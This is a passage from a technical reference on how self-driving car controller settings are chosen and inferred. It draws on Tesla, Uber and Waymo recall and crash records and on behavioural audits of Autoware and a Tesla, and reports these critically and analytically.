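Martinez-Baselga and colleagues wrote the requests themselves and tested them in simulation, so no passenger judged whether the ride matched the request. Another approach is to learn the weights from reactions to the ride. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, did this for speed, motion sickness and acceleration, though with simulated passengers. A formula gave each passenger's mood during a ride, and the software searched for weights that explained which rides the passenger preferred. Average mood improved in seven of nine cases.

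Their results suggest that no single set of weights suits everyone who says "I have motion sickness". With equal weights, one simulated passenger's average sickness on a ten-point scale was 0.25 at low susceptibility and 0.51 at high susceptibility. The model cannot determine a passenger's susceptibility from that statement alone.

The weights are also hard to check by reading them, so a fair test has to compare the rides they produce. For the highly susceptible version of this passenger, the learned weight on sickness was only 0.027, although sickness strongly affected his mood. Hard acceleration also causes sickness, so a high weight on smooth acceleration can have much of the same effect as a high weight on sickness.

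Another simulated passenger felt fine while her sickness stayed below 1 and terrible when it rose above 1. When she was highly susceptible to motion sickness, the learned weights kept her below 1 in three of four test rides. In the fourth she spent 7.75 seconds above it, and her average mood over the four rides fell from 0.75 to −33. She needed a limit on sickness, which a weighted sum cannot guarantee. A system that can respond to "I have motion sickness" only by adjusting weights treats sickness as something to trade against speed.

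### Coverage against justification

The clearest gain from using language models is coverage. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to more than 1,500 km of mapped roads in nine robotaxi regions in China and the United States. Experts would need far longer to do this by hand. The requirements were also used to monitor vehicles in a field test. However, the accuracy scores cover only the Chinese scenarios.

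Traceability depends on what the model is allowed to decide. An engineer can trace one of Jian's requirements to a provision and compare the two. In VLM-CASE, the engineer can check the label, the image and the row of the table to find out which was wrong. But the engineer can trace a weight of 0.40 only to a request and the model's explanation. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge doubts about whether such explanations are faithful, and rely on the passenger to object if the ride is wrong. That may be enough for comfort, but a passenger would have difficulty noticing that the weight on collision risk has fallen.

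Most of the driving studies used small or older models, and stronger ones would probably misread fewer laws and images. The numbers would still need justification, because the request does not contain the information needed to determine them. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026), which compared ways of tuning industrial controllers, found that the language model's reliability depended partly on a number already in its instructions. For one setting, a simple median of the data did better than the model.

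It is safer to let the model choose from settings that people have already tested, as VLM-CASE does with road surfaces. For motion sickness, the manufacturer could measure how real passengers respond to several acceleration limits and publish the results. The model would then only have to recognise that "I'm feeling dizzy" calls for one of those limits.

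## What recalls and investigations reveal about deployed settings

Companies rarely publish the margins, thresholds and weights in the cars they sell or run as taxis. The best public information about these settings comes from official records of defects and crashes. In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describing the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. After a serious crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigator, may examine the vehicle's data.

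Recall and investigation records cover only settings that caused trouble, and they vary in detail. Tesla and Uber disclosed numerical settings. Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator, has mostly described what its cars did, so outsiders have to infer the settings from the behaviour.

### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla added a "rolling stop" to Full Self-Driving (Beta), software that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. In January 2022 it recalled 53,822 cars to remove the feature. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla listed seven conditions for rolling through an intersection:

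- The driver had enabled the feature.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

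If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. In the notation used earlier for traffic rules, the sign requires

always (enters → hasStopped)

and Tesla's software followed

always (enters → hasStopped ∨ rollingStop),

where "rollingStop" is true when all seven conditions hold. For a car that met the other six, "stop" had become "stay below 5.6 mph". That speed is 2.5 metres per second, or 9 km/h, so the engineers may simply have picked a round metric number.

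The filing gives only two of the numbers. Software also needs thresholds for "relevant", "near" and "sufficient", which Tesla did not disclose. These thresholds matter because three of the conditions depend on what the cameras detect. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², a car at 5.6 mph needs about 2 metres to stop, which is short enough to avoid hitting a cyclist it has detected. If it has not detected the cyclist, it keeps rolling, whereas a full stop would give it more time to detect them.

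Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that "there were no safety issues". He said that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear, Insurance Journal reported. But the software allowed almost three times that speed. Tesla had told NHTSA that entering an intersection without a complete stop might increase the risk of a collision, though it knew of no crashes or injuries. NHTSA replied to Musk that the law on unreasonable safety risks also covers "intentional design choices that are unsafe".

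The software clearly did what its designers intended, and Tesla could remove the behaviour by switching it off. The dispute was over which commitment the setting should serve. Musk defended it as safe, but state laws require a complete stop even at an empty intersection. Drivers had to choose "Assertive" mode to get the feature, and they could not learn from that name that the car would break the law.

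### Tesla's later recall and investigation

The next large recall, in February 2023, covered all 362,758 cars with the software. Krisher (2023), in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*, reported that in NHTSA's own tests, cars sometimes failed to stop fully at stop signs, entered intersections on a yellow light without enough caution, or went straight from a turn-only lane. They could also respond too little to changes in the speed limit. Tesla carried out the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

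The 2023 findings describe behaviours, each with several possible causes. A car that fails to stop fully may have missed the sign, treated a low speed as a stop, or learned the habit from human drivers. The 2022 filing identified a feature that Tesla could switch off, but the 2023 findings do not identify the setting responsible, if there was one. An outsider therefore cannot tell what the update needed to change.

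In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition, supported by videos, which claimed that Tesla's driverless taxis drive too fast in active school zones. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), the evaluation covers about 1,000 vehicles, and the agency had not decided whether to open a full investigation. If the claim is right, the cars may be failing to recognise when a zone is active, or they may recognise it and still exceed the limit. A video taken from outside would look the same in both cases. (NHTSA is separately investigating how Tesla certified its Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals.)

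### The braking limits in the Uber crash

The most detailed disclosure of controller parameters came after an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. Uber gave investigators the vehicle's data, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the settings and how the software used them.

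Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit). It then held back its braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, although no alarm sounded. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to make the crash less severe.

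Uber said it had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. According to KQED, investigators wrote in their preliminary report that emergency braking had been disabled for a similar reason, to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior". The same concern led Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to propose gentler braking with a lower threshold, whereas Uber kept a high threshold and relied on the operator.

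In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph. Judging by the recorded speeds, Herzberg was about 22 metres away. The table gives rough estimates of what the impact speed would have been if the car had started braking then.

| Response, starting 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Braking up to 7 m/s², with Uber's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph |
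| Braking up to 7 m/s², with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph |
| Braking at 7 m/s² at once | about 17 mph |
| Braking at once at the 9 m/s² the car could manage on that road | stops just short |

The jerk limit, which looks like a comfort setting, mattered more than the braking limit. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time remaining before the collision. Removing the one-second delay alone would have done little except warn the operator earlier, because the software would still have classified the collision as unavoidable and slowed the car only gently.

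But the car should not have needed emergency braking. Its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. When the car was 3.9 seconds and about 74 metres away, braking at less than 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time.

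Uber's software also had no rule giving pedestrians who were not near a crossing an explicit goal, such as reaching the other side of the road. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only if it kept tracking them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The parameters determined how the car responded after perception and prediction had failed, so changing them fixed only part of the problem.

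The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving division had a list of core values at the time but no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and let the car brake hard even when this could only make a crash less severe. The new software also kept each object's movement history and included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. In Uber's simulation, it braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph. The original limits had therefore done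 less to prevent false alarms than Uber had assumed, at least at low speeds.

### A damage score for a pole

Waymo has disclosed nothing as precise, but one of its recalls revealed that its software uses damage scores. In May 2024 one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over slowly in a Phoenix alley, as Waymo recorded in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*. According to The Robot Report, Waymo said its update corrected an error in which the software "assigns a low damage score" to the pole. A planner that weighs possible damage against other aims will accept a higher risk of hitting something with a low score. Waymo did not publish the score. At the same time, it corrected its map, which had lacked the alley's hard road edge, so the record does not show whether the low score alone would have caused the collision.

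Another filing does not identify the type of fault. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars after collisions with gates and chains. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software had detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS [automated driving system] responded to the detection". It marked the form's space for the cause "not reported". In some of the 16 collisions mentioned in the filing, the software may have failed to detect a chain, while in others it may have detected the object and continued driving.

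### Waymo's more assertive driving

In 2025 people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars, known for their caution, had begun to drive more like human taxi drivers. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed the change. Cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and Ludwick said the company was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because it could not otherwise expand in such a busy city.

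He did not say which settings had changed. The evidence is what people saw. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding one. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, had just walked past the front of a waiting Waymo when it began to accelerate.

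Several changes could explain what Schreiber saw. In Autoware's crossing module, a shorter time margin after a pedestrian has crossed the car's path would have this effect. So would better predictions of the pedestrian's path or a larger reward for progress. The cause of the U-turn is also unclear. The car may have failed to detect the sign or relied on a map that lacked it, or its software may have given another aim more weight. Ludwick would not comment on individual incidents.

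One resident told Bindley that a friend had described a Waymo slowing down at an intersection without stopping. Waymo responded that it designs its cars to come to a full stop. Both accounts could be true, because a car can fail to do what its designers intended. The software might also treat the car as stopped below some low speed, as Autoware's module does for other road users. Tesla's recall put a 5.6 mph threshold on record. No such threshold is on record for Waymo, and a second-hand report is weak evidence that one exists. Police records would not have helped much either, because when Bindley wrote, California police could not issue a citation to a car without a driver.

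Ludwick did disclose one priority in words. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they should not obstruct traffic either, and Waymo's cars now cross the line to pass a stopped delivery truck. This treats the law as a cost, as Gerdes and Thornton recommended. Outsiders still do not know how long the car waits before crossing or how much clear road it requires.

### Stopping for school buses

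American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and its opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), judged it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars.

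Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars followed a rule not to impede priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A stopped school bus could therefore trigger two conflicting rules, one to stay stopped for the children and one to get out of the bus's way. If the software classified the car as impeding the bus, the second rule could override the first.

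That rule had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. In August 2025 Waymo released a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and the software then began to classify its own car as being in the way. The new predictions exposed a wrong priority between two rules. They could have caused cars to drive past school buses even if Waymo's engineers had changed no weight or threshold in the planner. The remedy reversed the priority, so staying still for the bus now comes first.

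It is less clear whether the remedy worked. Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, including five in November and one on 1 December. Some of the cars involved in November may not yet have had the update, but all of Waymo's cars had it by December. The district asked Waymo to suspend service around schools. Waymo declined because it considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

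The car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 did so for a different reason. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. The repaired priority could not help, because it applies only when the software classifies the bus as loading children, and the mistaken answer removed that classification. Requiring the car to wait until its own cameras detected the arm folding back would have prevented the pass, but it could also leave a car stuck behind a broken-down bus.

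NHTSA has since opened a recall query, a formal check of whether a remedy was adequate. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, reported in November that Waymo had received no citations for passing school buses since March. This is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the pass and act on it, and schools are closed for much of the summer. Wilson also places all 19 Austin incidents after the update, which conflicts with the district's count.

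### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

The main problem in Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 was how its cars responded to water they had detected. In San Antonio, a Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for such water. The cause could have been a threshold for how certain the software must be before it stops, a penalty for stopping on a fast road, or a missing rule about floods, but Waymo did not specify which in the filing. Until it had a permanent fix, Waymo kept its 3,791 cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads.

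The June 2026 recall covered 3,871 cars and concerned freeway construction. In April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway dangers, had not recognised the construction zone, or both.

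These two faults are different. A car that fails to recognise the cones needs better perception, while one that recognises them but enters the closed lane to avoid, say, a fast vehicle behind it gives the wrong relative weight to the two dangers. Waymo's update addressed both faults by improving recognition and giving construction zones more priority over other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in such a zone, which limits the harm from either fault. Because Waymo made all these changes together, the update's success or failure could not show which fault had been more common.

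Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the driverless operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide.

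Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns cars driving into closed lanes. The filing describes them as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" the lanes, which covers both perception and response. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, which protects road workers but doesn't correct whatever sent the cars into the closed lanes. It narrows the operational design domain, giving up some mobility to restore safety.

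The other recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for people directing traffic by hand, which Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. In a related incident on a freeway, highway patrol officers were weaving across the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, and a Waymo tried to overtake them, briefly using the shoulder. This failure looks more like a missing rule. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that no ordinary rule of the road covers the officers' manoeuvre, yet most drivers who encounter it for the first time slow down and stay behind. Programmers could add a rule for it, but only after someone had thought of the case or a car had encountered it.

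In the school bus case and both freeway cases, incidents continued after a first fix. Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised blame-free crashes, wrote *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* after the June recall. Koopman questions how the company validates its quick fixes and asks whether a move towards end-to-end machine learning has made them harder to get right. In such a system, one learned model handles most of the steps from sensors to steering, so there may be no separate threshold to correct. The filings do not settle whether this is why incidents continued, but they do show that a company's description of a repaired setting is poor evidence of how its cars will behave.

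### Fewer injuries despite broken rules

Waymo's crash record is much better than this list of failures might suggest. In September 2026, the company reported that over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it counted crashes regardless of fault, which is the measure Koopman wanted alongside at-fault crashes.

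The 82 per cent reduction amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes. That implies human drivers would have had about 1,026 over the same distance, or 3.8 per million miles, while Waymo's cars had about 185, or 0.7 per million.

These rates show how a fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still break a safety rule repeatedly. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the school bus fault, all from a seven-week period in autumn 2025. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about 2 million miles a week, or about 14 million miles over that period. At the average rates, human drivers would have had about 53 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 10. None of the 12 cited passes caused a collision. If each had caused an injury crash, Waymo's total would have been about 22, less than half the human figure.

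The average risk barely reflects this fault, because cars seldom meet a stopped school bus and most illegal passes harm nobody. Everyone on the road benefits from fewer crashes, but the added danger falls on children getting off a bus. The fleet kept a commitment to reduce injuries, but only part of one that also includes obeying the law or protecting children in particular.

Software faults also spread differently from human ones, because an error in Waymo's software is present in every car that runs it. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on a single day. In the Austin incident of January 2026, five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers do not set a high standard, but each of those drivers made a separate mistake. Shared software also makes repair quicker, since one update can correct thousands of cars.

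Strict obedience also has drawbacks, which riders noticed before Waymo changed its cars' driving style. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in them, told Bindley that she used to avoid taking one downtown. A Waymo she was riding in once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now finds the cars as agile as a human driver, although they sometimes pass other cars uncomfortably closely. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 riders of Chinese robotaxis and found that over-cautious driving was among the most prominent frustrations. Other riders felt safer because the cars were cautious and law-abiding. The riders were all under 30, and there were too few of them to show which view is more common.

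A more assertive style mainly benefits passengers and the traffic behind them, while people on foot, like Schreiber, may lose some of the room they had. The crash figures do not suggest that this has made serious injuries more common. Waymo reported 91 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in late 2025 and 95 per cent fewer in 2026. But each figure covers all the miles driven to date, and the fleet's cities and roads changed between the two reports, so they cannot isolate the effect of the new style. They also exclude people who were startled but unhurt.

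To judge how well automated cars follow a particular rule, the public would need figures for that rule, such as the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally and the same share for human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at the human rate before it decided on the school bus recall, but the recall filing includes neither figure.

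## Auditing behaviour from outside

In a behavioural audit, the auditor checks what a vehicle does, without access to its code or parameters. The auditor can stage encounters on a track or in a simulator, compare the vehicle's driving with traffic law, or infer the settings that might have produced recorded driving. Unlike a recall filing, an audit does not depend on the company's own account of its settings. But auditors also have to turn "safe" or "considerate" into numbers, which need as much scrutiny as the company's.

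### Grading encounters by how people brake

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually detailed two-part assessment from the University of Michigan in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. The Behavioral Competency Test puts a car through set encounters. The Driving Intelligence Test runs it for whole laps through simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes. In both, the testers control the other road users and judge the car only by how it moves.

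*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades the difficulty of an encounter by how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision, compared with how hard people brake. In 11,701 recorded examples of human braking in response to cut-ins, the hardest 10 per cent exceeded 1.96 m/s² and the hardest 1 per cent exceeded 4.41 m/s². A cut-in is low-risk if it requires braking of between 0.27 and 1.96 m/s², medium-risk up to 4.41 m/s², and high-risk up to 7.06 m/s². Anything above that exceeds the grip of a dry road and counts as infeasible.

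Suppose a car is closing at 5 m/s on another that has cut in 4 metres ahead and holds its speed. Braking at 5²/(2 × 4) = 3.1 m/s² just avoids contact, so the case is medium-risk. With a gap of 2.5 metres, the car needs 5 m/s², which is high-risk. With 1.7 metres, it needs 7.4 m/s², which is infeasible. This calculation assumes the car brakes instantly. If it took half a second to begin braking, it would already have covered the 2.5-metre gap and hit the other car.

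The testers left out infeasible and trivial cases and sampled high-risk cases most densely. They drew up 783 cases for 14 competencies and ran each case three times. A single collision meant failing that competency.

Runs without a collision fall into five categories, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. The limits for three of the measures are:

| Measure | Aggressive | Assertive | Normal | Conservative | Ultra-conservative |
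|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap behind a car at steady speed | under 0.5 s | 0.5–0.9 s | 0.9–2.2 s | 2.2–3.0 s | over 3.0 s |
| Time between one road user leaving the shared space and the other entering it | under 1 s | 1–1.5 s | 1.5–2 s | 2–5 s | 5 s or more |
| Smallest gap in a cut-in, as a share of the starting gap | under 0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | over 0.8 |

Some of these limits come from outside sources. German traffic law, for example, treats a time gap under 0.9 seconds as dangerous. The researchers chose the limits in the last row to suit their own test, and call them "engineering calibrations". Even a sourced limit involves a choice. A steady gap of 1 second is normal on this scale, but the German insurers' study counted any gap under 2 seconds as critical, so two auditors could film the same car and disagree about whether it keeps a safe distance.

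### Six passes out of fourteen

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware, the open-source package whose crossing module appeared at the start of this reference, in a simulated copy of the university's test track. It passed 6 of the 14 competencies. The table shows seven of the 14.

| Encounter | Runs that ended in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on a marked crossing | 0% | Pass |
| Car cutting in | 0% | Pass |
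| Autoware turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% | Fail |
| Car merging into a roundabout | 46% | Fail |
| Oncoming car turning left across Autoware's path | 56% | Fail |
| Oncoming car straying into the lane | 71% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 79% | Fail |

The difference between the results of the two pedestrian tests matters most for a commitment to protect pedestrians. Autoware approached at the same speed in both tests, and the testers graded both against the same braking limits, so physical difficulty probably explains little of the difference. An auditor who tested only marked crossings would have concluded that the software protects pedestrians.

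When an oncoming car strayed into its lane, Autoware did not steer away in any of the 153 runs. An outsider can establish this with confidence, but cannot tell whether the software lacks an evasive manoeuvre or has one that it penalises too heavily to use.

Where Autoware passed, it was mostly over-cautious. When following another car at a steady speed, it kept a gap of 5.5 to 9.4 seconds. After a pedestrian had left its path at a crossing, it waited at least 2 seconds in 93 per cent of runs, but less than a second in six of the 150.

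The exception was when a car in the next lane drifted into Autoware's lane just ahead. In 51 per cent of runs, the gap shrank to less than a fifth of its starting length before the encroachment was over, which counted as aggressive. In 31 of the 108 runs, Autoware's front passed the other car's rear. Yet by a measure based on time to collision, 66 per cent of the same runs were ultra-conservative. Both results can be true because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had pointed out, the time to collision stays long when a very short gap is closing slowly.

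The overall category therefore depends on how the testers combine the measures. According to the paper, each run's category is set by its worst measure, and the published counts fit an order of precedence from aggressive to assertive to ultra-conservative. In the cut-in test, this rule puts 79 per cent of runs in the ultra-conservative category, compared with 19 per cent if runs were judged only by how much of the gap remained.

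The 51 per cent also reflects the choice of cases. The aggressive runs included 36 of the 45 high-risk runs, 19 of the 33 medium-risk runs and none of the 30 low-risk runs. With more low-risk cases, the same software would have looked less aggressive. The figure describes how Autoware handles a difficult set of encounters, so it does not measure how often the software responds aggressively in everyday traffic.

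A pass comes with a stated confidence of 95 per cent. Liu and colleagues derive this figure by assuming that a car that passes one case would also pass similar cases, and in practice they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This is risky. In their lap tests, Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout only when another car edged in at one particular relative position, a fault that a grid of test cases could easily have missed.

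### A thousand times the human crash rate

The Driving Intelligence Test simulates ordinary traffic because preset encounters cannot show how often a car crashes. The simulated human drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and the researchers adjusted these lapses to reproduce the mix of crashes in real records. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data.

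At that rate, a test car would drive for a very long time before anything happened. The simulator therefore makes dangerous behaviour more common and reduces the weight of each resulting crash to compensate, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of the car once in 10,000 approaches. If the simulator raises this to once in 10, it counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated rate stays correct on average if the original traffic model is right.

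Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated rate was 0.00301 crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles. The human rate is one every 333,000 miles. The testers gave Autoware the true positions of everything around it, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to see something. But it includes bumps at under 5 mph, and many such bumps by human drivers probably never reach official records. Under-reporting would have to be enormous to explain a factor of 1,000. The result doesn't show how often commercial robotaxis, such as Waymo's, crash.

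### Ten cases for a Tesla

The Michigan team also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving on the real track. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car that turned left across the Tesla's path and a dummy child that crossed the road outside a pedestrian crossing. The testers added only a positioning system to the Tesla, which they used to time the start of each encounter. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five of each kind, at about 20 mph.

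These were two of the encounters that Autoware had failed in simulation. A car that hit the pedestrian in 79 per cent of cases would almost never get through five without a collision, so the test can distinguish a very poor performer from a better one. It cannot show that the Tesla is safe in these situations, because a car that failed 26 per cent of the time would still pass ten independent cases about one time in twenty. The team presents the test as a demonstration that outsiders can test a commercial car this way.

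### Twenty research cars and the rules of priority

A car that avoids collisions can still break other commitments, such as obeying the law. Jian and colleagues built a monitor that checks a moving car against the requirements they had derived from Chinese traffic law. They used it on 20 automated driving systems from research institutions at a national competition. The cars drove on real roads among virtual road users, and a monitor in the boot of each car received data on how the car and the virtual road users moved.

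More than half of the systems failed to give way to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at a junction without signals or pedestrians on a marked crossing. Seventeen of the 20 crossed lane markings illegally, by cutting across double yellow lines, changing lanes over solid white ones or straddling a dashed line for too long. Experts verified the monitor's results.

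These figures count systems that broke a rule at least once across 15 scenarios that the researchers designed to provoke violations. If every system crossed a marking illegally in 12 per cent of the scenarios, independently each time, about 85 per cent of them would do so at least once in the 15 scenarios. The test shows that the weakness was widespread among these research systems, but not how often they would break the law on an ordinary drive.

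Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent road users mainly as physical objects, such as boxes with a position and speed, and not by who has legal priority. This would explain a car that avoids hitting an ambulance but does not make way for it. However, the evidence consists of the cars' movements, which fit several other explanations. The software might recognise priority but give it too little weight, wrongly predict that the car can get through first, or fail to identify the ambulance as an emergency vehicle. No software could have made that identification if the virtual traffic reached the cars as a list of unlabelled boxes.

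The explanation also covers only part of the results. A solid line has nothing to do with how the software represents other road users. The software could cross it illegally because it detects the line poorly, lacks a rule against crossing, or has a planner that penalises crossing, as Gerdes and Thornton recommended, but sets the penalty too low.

In one of the Michigan tests, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light to let a car on the cross street pass, although that car was facing a red light. Autoware had predicted the car's path without considering the signal, and so without considering the car's legal duty to stop. At roundabouts, it relied too much on having priority. It did not slow down for a driver who was clearly about to enter without yielding, and reacted only when the other car was in its path. Liu and colleagues recorded several crashes of this kind. Software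 that represents priority can therefore fail by relying on it too much, as an RSS car may when it has a green light and a pedestrian steps out.

A better test of the explanation would change only the legal situation. The auditor could run the same encounter twice, with identical positions and speeds, but move the give-way line from one road to the other for the second run. If the car behaves the same way both times, priority has no effect on it in that encounter. Sisask and colleagues did something close to this when they hid the stop lines from their simulated cars, and it made almost no difference. Even this test would not show whether priority is missing from the software or present with a negligible weight.

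### Working backwards to a setting

Auditors can also use recordings of ordinary driving. Waymo has published a large dataset of movements that its cars recorded, and researchers use it to estimate the distances the cars keep.

A recorded gap depends on at least two drivers. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found that drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo left a median gap of 7.58 metres, compared with 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. They also cut in at higher speeds ahead of a Waymo, about 52 km/h against 38, but the gaps were still shorter when speeds were similar. At 52 km/h, a car covers 7.58 metres in about half a second. The driver cutting in chooses this gap, so it doesn't measure Waymo's safety margin. An auditor can learn more about Waymo's settings from how quickly the car restores its distance afterwards.

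The finding also bears on the earlier question of whether long gaps invite cut-ins, which Althoff and Lösch could not answer by replaying recordings. People seem willing to move in closer ahead of a Waymo, but it is unclear from the gaps alone whether this is because they expect it to yield, or whether they also cut in more often.

The published recordings may also be a poor record of how the cars drive now. For *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) filmed Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023 and compared their driving with the dataset. The footage included only seven cases of a taxi moving off in a queue at a green light, but in all of them the taxi crossed the junction's starting line about 2 seconds after the car in front, quicker than in any of the dataset's 169 cases. The dataset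 also contained too few short gaps and sudden stops.

One reason may be the dataset's age, since its driving dates from before 2021. Another possible reason is that Waymo's software smooths each recorded path by using later moments to correct earlier ones, which can remove the abrupt movements an auditor most needs to see. Human drivers in the dataset also moved off more slowly than those in an older traffic-camera study, at every queue position the researchers compared. Differences between the junctions might explain that, but updates to the driving software cannot.

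Independent filming does not rely on the company's data, but it has measurement errors. In the helicopter study, the error in the distance between two cars had a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres. At 10 m/s, this is 0.15 seconds, so a single observation is not enough to distinguish a time gap of 1 second from one of 1.1 seconds.

### Why a claim is easier to refute than to confirm

Even perfect measurements may fit more than one setting. A common model of a car that follows another is

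acceleration = k₁ × (gap − τ × speed) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − speed),

where τ is the time gap the car aims for, and k₁ and k₂ determine how strongly it reacts to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. When both cars travel steadily, both brackets are zero. If the car stays 30 metres behind at 20 m/s, the auditor learns that τ is 1.5 seconds but learns nothing about k₁ or k₂.

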